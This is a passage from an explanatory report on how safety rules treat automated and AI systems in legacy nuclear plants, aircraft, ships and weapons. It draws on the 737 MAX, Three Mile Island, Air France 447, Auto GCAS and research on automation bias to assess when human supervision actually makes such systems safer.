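Uncertainty about the review adds to the delay. According to the NRC's *DI&C Path Forward Action Plan* (2016), some companies wanted the safety benefits of digital systems but hesitated to apply. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, blamed the NRC's "outdated and unwieldy regulations" in *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*. The institute has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint is consistent with Oconee's experience. A strict review also carries a risk, because it can keep ageing equipment in use for years longer.

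### What the NRC proposes to change

In 2018 the NRC issued guidance on when an owner may make a digital upgrade under section 50.59 without prior approval. The decision depends partly on a qualitative assessment of the likelihood of failure. Many readers thought the guidance excluded the systems that trip the reactor and start emergency cooling. In November 2026 the agency published a draft that would remove the wording that led to this reading. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) quotes the NRC as saying that the wording "gave a mistaken impression". The draft would not change the rule itself, so an owner replacing a trip system would still have to show that the new software met none of the criteria for a licence amendment, which is hard because of common-cause failure.

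The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, includes a larger change. It would give owners another way to show that a change to a plant causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. They could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor's core or release radioactive material. The model would have to be one that the NRC had accepted for an earlier use and that fully covered the change. The plant would also have to keep its safety margins and independent layers of protection. The other criteria would stay the same.

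For conventional equipment this could be an improvement, because a number is easier to check than an engineer's opinion that an increase is "minimal". It would help much less with learned software. For a new trip system, the model would calculate roughly

added risk = trips needed per year × added chance that the trip fails × chance that the backup then fails

Under existing NRC guidance, an added risk below one in a million per year counts as very small. If the trip is needed once a year and the backup fails one time in ten, staying below that limit means the new trip's failure probability can be at most one in 100,000 higher than the old one's. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, engineers would need about 300,000 representative demands without a failure to show a failure probability of one in 100,000. If an owner guessed a neural network's failure probability instead, the calculated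 risk would look precise but mean little.

The July proposal would also let owners change some methods of safety analysis without separate approval, if the NRC had approved their programme for checking such methods. The NRC argues, fairly, that modern simulations are often more accurate than those in a plant's original documents, and that the present rule discourages owners from using them. But if an owner changes the equipment and the method of analysis at the same time, an apparent improvement in safety may come only from the new method. In the 1990s the NRC's staff therefore asked owners to use the same method to analyse the plant before and after a change. An approved programme should keep that requirement.

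Neither document is final. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version of the July proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Both documents would leave more decisions to owners, so the NRC's inspections would matter more, but the agency may have fewer people to carry them out. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, an NRC commissioner says the agency has been losing its most experienced staff.

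### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of a change to an older design involved the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA approved the first 737 in December 1967. Boeing developed later generations under the same type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design, and the FAA added the 737 MAX 8 to it in March 2017.

Under the changed-product rule, 14 C.F.R. § 21.101, a company that makes a significant change to an approved aircraft must normally meet current requirements. The rule makes exceptions for areas that the change does not affect, and for cases where meeting a current requirement would be impractical or add little to safety. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, kept an older system for alerting pilots to faults, even though the system did not fully meet current requirements.

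The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like the older aircraft so that pilots would need little extra training. The company therefore added MCAS, a function that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

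MCAS originally acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when two different kinds of measurement both indicated a need for it, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. The new version could act repeatedly, moving the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. It needed only one measurement, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which it took from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

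Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category of failure that FAA guidance allows about once in 100,000 flight hours. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to do so in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transport committee.

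This rating made the single sensor acceptable. If MCAS relies on one sensor, and that sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 hours, MCAS will act wrongly about that often. That is tolerable for a major failure but 10,000 times too often for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out the design because no single failure may cause a catastrophe. With two independent sensors, and a rule that MCAS does nothing if they disagree, MCAS would act wrongly only if both sensors were wrong in the same way at the same time. The chance of this in any one hour would be about one in 10 billion.

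On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA soon estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

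The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the wrong assumptions about pilots, the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals and the misaligned part. The House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and the FAA's poor oversight. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about the extension of MCAS.

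In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries issued the report that dealt most directly with the rules for older designs. The panel found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The changed-product rule also focuses review on the parts that change, so reviewers can miss the effect on the aircraft as a whole. The panel recommended that reviewers assess how each change affects the entire aircraft, including its crew.

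The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the wing's angle becomes too high, and can never move the tail farther than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

The old type certificate encouraged Boeing to make the MAX behave like its predecessors, and reviewing changes individually made it easier to miss how much authority one of them, MCAS, had gained. A new certificate might still not have prevented the accidents, because Boeing could have made the same mistake about pilots' reactions on a new aircraft. An MCAS based on machine learning would have needed the same two protections, a second sensor and a limit on how far it could move the tail.

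### How new rules treat existing systems

In most sectors, an existing installation keeps its approval until someone changes it enough to require a new one. Only a few rules set a date by which it must comply even if no one has changed it.

| Sector | What usually triggers a new review or newer requirements |
|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | An NRC backfit, or a change that needs a licence amendment |
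| Aircraft | A significant change, for the areas it affects |
| US chemical plants | A change to the process or equipment, which the company reviews itself |
| US medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| AI systems in the EU | A significant change in design, or a 2030 deadline for public authorities |
| Ships | Nothing under the autonomous-ship code, which is voluntary |
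| US autonomous weapons | A substantial change to an approved weapon or its use |

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, an AI system that was on the market or in service before a cut-off date must meet the duties for high-risk systems only if its design changes significantly after that date. In 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties and tying the cut-off to their new starting dates, which would make the cut-off 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure.

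A water company that installs an AI safety component in 2027 could therefore use it for decades without the supplier having to meet the high-risk duties. The exemption might end if the supplier retrained the model or gave it control of new equipment, but the Act does not say exactly how large a change must be to end it. This gives both companies a reason to avoid improvements, or to describe them as small. The exemption does not cover practices the Act prohibits.

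Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. A city that runs its own waterworks might therefore face a deadline that a private company with identical software could ignore. The distinction makes little sense for a water-pressure controller, because the danger is the same whoever owns the pipes, although public bodies may owe citizens a higher standard in decisions about benefits or policing.

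IMO's code for autonomous ships covers functions, regardless of a ship's age. An owner who adds collision-avoidance software to a 15-year-old cargo ship can ask the flag State to approve it under the code. Many construction rules in SOLAS, by contrast, apply only to ships built after a certain date. Governments still have to decide how the mandatory code planned for 2032 will apply to ships already in service. Da Luz recommends that the trials before then include software updates that change how work is divided between people and software. Such an update could give an old ship a new function overnight, without any visible change.

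The US weapons directive, an internal policy, sets no date for withdrawing older weapons. Many of them, including the Phalanx gun that has defended US warships since 1980, fit its exemption for supervised defences against fast attacks. The directive requires a new senior review only after a substantial change. This works if each change is assessed honestly, but a weapon that receives a small software update every month could become very different within a few years without any single update requiring a review.

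### Which remedies work?

An inventory is the cheapest remedy, and the others depend on it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to list every AI component and every component that relies on one. They also suggest asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the software inside a product. An inventory of an old plant will never be perfect, but the owner can test it. If engineers physically inspect 300 devices chosen at random and find all of them correctly listed, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the plant's devices are missing or wrongly described. The engineers have to look inside the devices, since an unlisted chip or radio may not be visible from outside.

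Contract terms can prevent new problems. A buyer can require the right to turn off AI features, and notice from the supplier if the AI is found to give bad advice or act wrongly. The owner should also test the plant with the features off, because the equipment may no longer work properly without them, and repeat the test after each update in case it has turned them back on. Contract terms cannot help with equipment bought years ago from a company that no longer exists. They are most useful when an old part needs replacing, which is also when unwanted software tends to be introduced.

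An external monitor suits old equipment better than most remedies because nobody has to understand or alter the software it supervises. If a chemical plant cannot determine what is inside a 25-year-old controller, it can add a separate pressure sensor and a simple relay that closes the inlet valve. Monitors still have the weaknesses described earlier, and installing one may require a shutdown. In a nuclear plant, the owner must also evaluate the addition of a monitor as a change under section 50.59.

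Only a retirement date guarantees that an old installation will eventually meet newer rules or close. Such dates are politically difficult because the cost falls on companies that have broken no law. In 2008 Congress gave US railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control, which automatically brakes a train to prevent certain accidents. Most railways were not ready, so Congress extended the deadline, and the railways finished in December 2020. Governments also set dates for withdrawing single-hulled oil tankers, and brought those dates forward after two major spills off Europe.

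Both cases involved a specific hazard and a proven replacement. A deadline makes sense for an old controller that shares its sensor with the protection system, since engineers know how to separate the two. Retiring every system of a certain age makes less sense, because a simple relay from 1975 with a good record may be safer than its digital replacement. Regulators could instead require a full review of each older installation every ten years, covering all the changes since the last review, and set deadlines only for fixing the faults it finds. Such a review, which the UK already requires for its nuclear sites, would catch the ten small changes that section 50.59 lets an owner assess one at a time.

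## Does keeping a person in control make these systems safer?

Keeping a person in control makes an automated system safer if that person has the time, information and practice to correct its mistakes. Otherwise, it often adds little. Many of the limits described so far depend on someone noticing an error and stepping in. In experiments, people often fail to do this, especially when the machine is usually right. But people have saved aircraft after failures that the automated systems on board could not handle.

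### The ironies of automation

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These usually include taking over when the automation fails. More may depend on the operator as the control system becomes more advanced.

The first difficulty is that operators lose their skill without practice. An experienced operator can move a chemical process to a new setting smoothly in a few steps, while a beginner tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Someone who has watched an automatic system for years may control the plant like a beginner. That person also takes over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

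Suppose a plant's automation hands control back once a month and five crews share the work. Each crew takes over two or three times a year. If a better system hands back control only once in ten years, each crew can expect to wait 50 years. Suppose also that the lack of practice raises the chance of a mishandled takeover from one in 100 to one in ten, which are HSE's best and usual figures for an operator. The expected number of accidents changes from

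12 × 0.01 = 0.12 a year to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year

The plant is 12 times safer, although each takeover is ten times as dangerous. Bainbridge's argument is therefore not a reason to reject automation. But an owner who assumed the crews would stay as skilled would underestimate the remaining risk tenfold.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that preparation.

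Watching for rare faults is hard too. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. If a computer uses more information than a person can and decides faster, Bainbridge called checking each decision as it happens "an impossible task".

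Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift and regular practice on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

Doctors who use AI may lose skill in a similar way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain some of the drop.

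### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists use "complacency" to mean a decline in how well people monitor an automatic system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem that the machine did not report, or to follow a wrong instruction.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested complacency with a simulated flying task. Participants steered, managed fuel and watched an automatic system that was supposed to correct engine faults. They noticed about 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the system did well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's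 attention. A supervisor with several jobs is therefore a weaker safeguard than one who only monitors the system.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested automation bias on students in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually told them when to act, and all had instruments that were always correct. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65 per cent of responses followed it.

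Catching 59 per cent of problems would reduce the risk by a factor of about 2.4, well short of the factor of ten in HSE's planning figure. Laboratory results from students are a poor guide to how trained operators perform, but expertise does not remove the effect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
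|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions best, but were still wrong more than half the time.

More recent experiments used real AI systems. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), released before peer review, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model since replaced by newer ones. All had received 20 hours of training in using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, and the others scored 85 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. The other doctors had correct AI advice, so the trial does not show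 whether doctors would have done better with no AI.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology specialists estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

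Adding a person can also make a system perform worse than the machine would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Few of these experiments involved safety equipment, but the results are evidence against assuming that human review always adds protection.

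### Three Mile Island

Operators can also stop a machine that is doing the right thing. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor tripped, all as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room made the valve appear closed, because it showed only the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position.

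About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. Their training had stressed never letting it fill completely. They concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they stopped one pump and cut back the flow from the other. In fact the reactor was losing water, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was keeping the tank's level high.

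In the Three Mile Island accident, part of the reactor core was uncovered, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no detectable effect on public health. President Carter's commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The operators at Three Mile Island were not unusually careless. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, when they cut back the emergency water after a similar valve stuck open. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and its operators found the fault in about 20 minutes, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

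People also stopped the leak at Three Mile Island. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor who had recently arrived had the crew close a second valve in the same pipe. The automatic system could not have diagnosed the stuck valve, but it followed a sound rule of adding water when the pressure was low. Afterwards, the NRC told the owners of similar reactors to leave the emergency water running until they met certain conditions, such as cooling water well below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but they needed better evidence before doing so.

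### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and left two copilots to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting.

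The wrong readings lasted at most 61 seconds. The procedure for lost airspeed was mainly to control the nose angle and engine power, but neither copilot called for it. The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply and, in less than a minute, the aircraft had left the range in which it could fly normally. It then stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first wrong readings.

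A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The design made the warning harder to interpret. If the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data that triggered the warning, so it could stop while the aircraft was still stalled. No message clearly indicated to the crew that the airspeed readings disagreed. Other cockpit guidance may have led them to think their actions were right.

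Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the lost-airspeed procedure at high altitude in an aircraft. Engineers had rated the loss of airspeed as "major" because they assumed pilots would keep control and quickly find the right procedure. BEA concluded that this assumption did not hold in the accident. Boeing later made a similar assumption about pilots when it rated MCAS.

At Three Mile Island, a rule against human intervention would probably have saved the reactor. On Air France 447, the autopilot had already disconnected, so the same rule would have left nobody flying. Better-trained pilots might have saved the aircraft, and crews on other flights had landed safely after losing their airspeed readings. A simple automatic mode that held the nose and engine power steady for a minute might also have worked. EASA's study of reduced crews raised a related concern about pilots who have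 to take over suddenly after resting.

### A machine that supervises the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) reverses the usual arrangement by having software monitor the pilot's flying. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground to detect an impending crash. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article, the software first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity, and returns control. The pilot can override it.

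Its designers had three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm, for example by exceeding what the aircraft or pilot can withstand.
2. Do not interfere with normal flying, including low-level missions and close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Avoiding needless intervention ranks above preventing a crash, because an aircraft that climbs suddenly in close formation could hit another, and pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

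The software can wait longer than a person could before pulling up, so it makes fewer needless interventions. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees at 268 metres a second. Pulling out at five times the force of gravity uses about 250 metres of height. The aircraft is losing 134 metres of height a second, so a system that had to wait three seconds for approval would have to request it about 400 metres higher. It would then interrupt many low passes that the pilot intended. In this case, requiring human approval would make the system less safe and more annoying.

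A student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 training flight. The aircraft fell from more than 3 miles to below 4,400 feet before its automatic ground collision avoidance software pulled it out of the dive. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated. Even 12 pilots is more than the 10 the Air Force had expected the system to save over the remaining life of its F-16s.

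What counts as a "save" is partly a matter of judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counted as saves, but Lockheed Martin counted only one of them. In one disputed case, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. Save totals also leave out needless interventions and crashes the software failed to prevent. In testing, the software performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which supports a failure rate below about one in 560 if the tests were independent and realistic.

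This is still strong evidence for automatic control of one narrow function. Crashes into the ground caused about 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, and an unconscious pilot cannot approve a recovery. The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Taiwan's air force sought the ground-collision avoidance system after a fatal F-16 crash in 2018, but installation was delayed because its older aircraft had analogue flight controls and the American version needed digital ones. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that Taiwan's defence minister hoped to finish installing it by the end of 2027. A former instructor pilot warned against blaming a January 2026 crash on the lack of the system, because it depends on the aircraft's mission computer and could not have worked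 if that computer had failed.

### The case for human control

Defenders of human control object that accident records make people look worse than they are. Investigators study crashes, but usually not the small faults that pilots notice and deal with. In 2013 a US government and industry working group reported that crews handle some kind of equipment malfunction on about one normal flight in five. At that rate, a million flights would include about 200,000 with a malfunction. If one of those flights crashed because of a pilot's mistake, the accident record would include that mistake but not the other 199,999 flights, on which the crew handled the malfunction.

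The supporters of Auto GCAS had a similar problem with data. The Air Force had halted the programme partly because of a study that did not include flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident rates. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, added the missing hours, which made the case for the system clear. A fair assessment of human control needs the same kind of data. Many of the 200,000 malfunctions would be trivial, and equipment could have handled some of the others, so the figure does not measure how many accidents people prevent.

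People are most valuable when something happens that nobody planned for. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus shortly after take-off from New York. The captain judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The aircraft's software also helped by preventing a stall during the descent. Human judgement also mattered in 1983, when Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a missile warning was false.

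*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an "indispensable asset", though engineers tend to treat it as a fault to eliminate, and that few of the usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would work without it. Bainbridge similarly observed that procedures cannot cover every event, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover an event. But people also improvise badly, as the operators at Three Mile Island and the copilots of Air France 447 did.

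The defenders also argue that someone must answer for what a machine does. The ship code and the US weapons directive both keep a person responsible for this reason. But a person can be responsible without having much control. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not identify her correctly. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off when Uber's software was driving, and relied on the woman in the driver's seat to intervene. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the woman, who had been looking away, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

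The driver had clearly neglected her job, but that job was to spend long hours watching a car that mostly drives well, and Bainbridge thought people could not do that kind of work reliably. The need to hold someone responsible is a good reason to name a person or a company, but it doesn't show that the person named can prevent an accident. The company that designs the system can often do more to prevent one.

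### What makes supervision work?

A supervisor needs time to notice a problem, understand it and act. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute. If the danger develops faster than a person can respond, the equipment should act first, as automatic reactor shutdown systems do.

The supervisor also needs information from a source other than the machine being checked. A separate pressure gauge can reveal that an AI controller is wrong, whereas a confident explanation from the controller may repeat its mistake. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails, and making its workings visible can reduce those problems. A display should help if it shows what the machine is doing and how close it is to its limits. At Three Mile Island, a light that showed the valve's true position would have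 been more useful than another alarm.

According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. That is easy to arrange on a long flight but may be unsafe on a reactor, where a simulator is better. Practice also has to include the rare failures. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to use simulators to practise full stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed, the two problems the Air France crew could not handle.

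Finally, the supervisor needs the authority to stop the machine and must be free to use that authority. A needless reactor shutdown is expensive, and if managers punish such mistakes, operators may wait too long to shut down a reactor when they should. The table compares how several limits meet these needs.

| Limit and status | Time | Information | Practice | Authority to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
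| US rules for existing reactors (binding) | Automatic trips handle the fastest faults | The NRC reviews control-room design | Minimum shifts each quarter and a yearly operating test | Yes |
| IMO's autonomous-ship code (voluntary) | "Ample time", but no figure | Enough to take control | Qualifications at least equal to those of officers at sea | Yes, through an independent override |
| US weapons directive (internal policy) | No minimum | Understandable controls and status displays | Training, but no set amount | Yes, for supervised weapons |
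| EU AI Act's high-risk duties (binding, but not yet in application) | No minimum | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Training, but no set amount | Yes |

All four sets of rules give a person the authority to stop the system, which is the easiest of these safeguards to write into a rule. Only the reactor rules require regular practice, and none sets a minimum time that a person must have to respond. The EU AI Act requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the doctors in the GPT-4o trial had been trained in AI and still followed bad advice. A rule that relies on human intervention would be stronger if it required the owner to show that typical staff can respond in the time available while doing their other work.

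Owners can test directly whether human reviewers catch an AI system's errors. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them. A plant could similarly add known errors to some of an AI system's maintenance recommendations, and remove them before anyone acted on them. The staff should know about the tests, because Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate makes operators distrust it. If reviewers caught all 30 of 30 planted errors, the owner could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind. If they caught only 18, human review would cut the risk by a factor of about 2.5, and the owner would have to get the rest of the protection from equipment.
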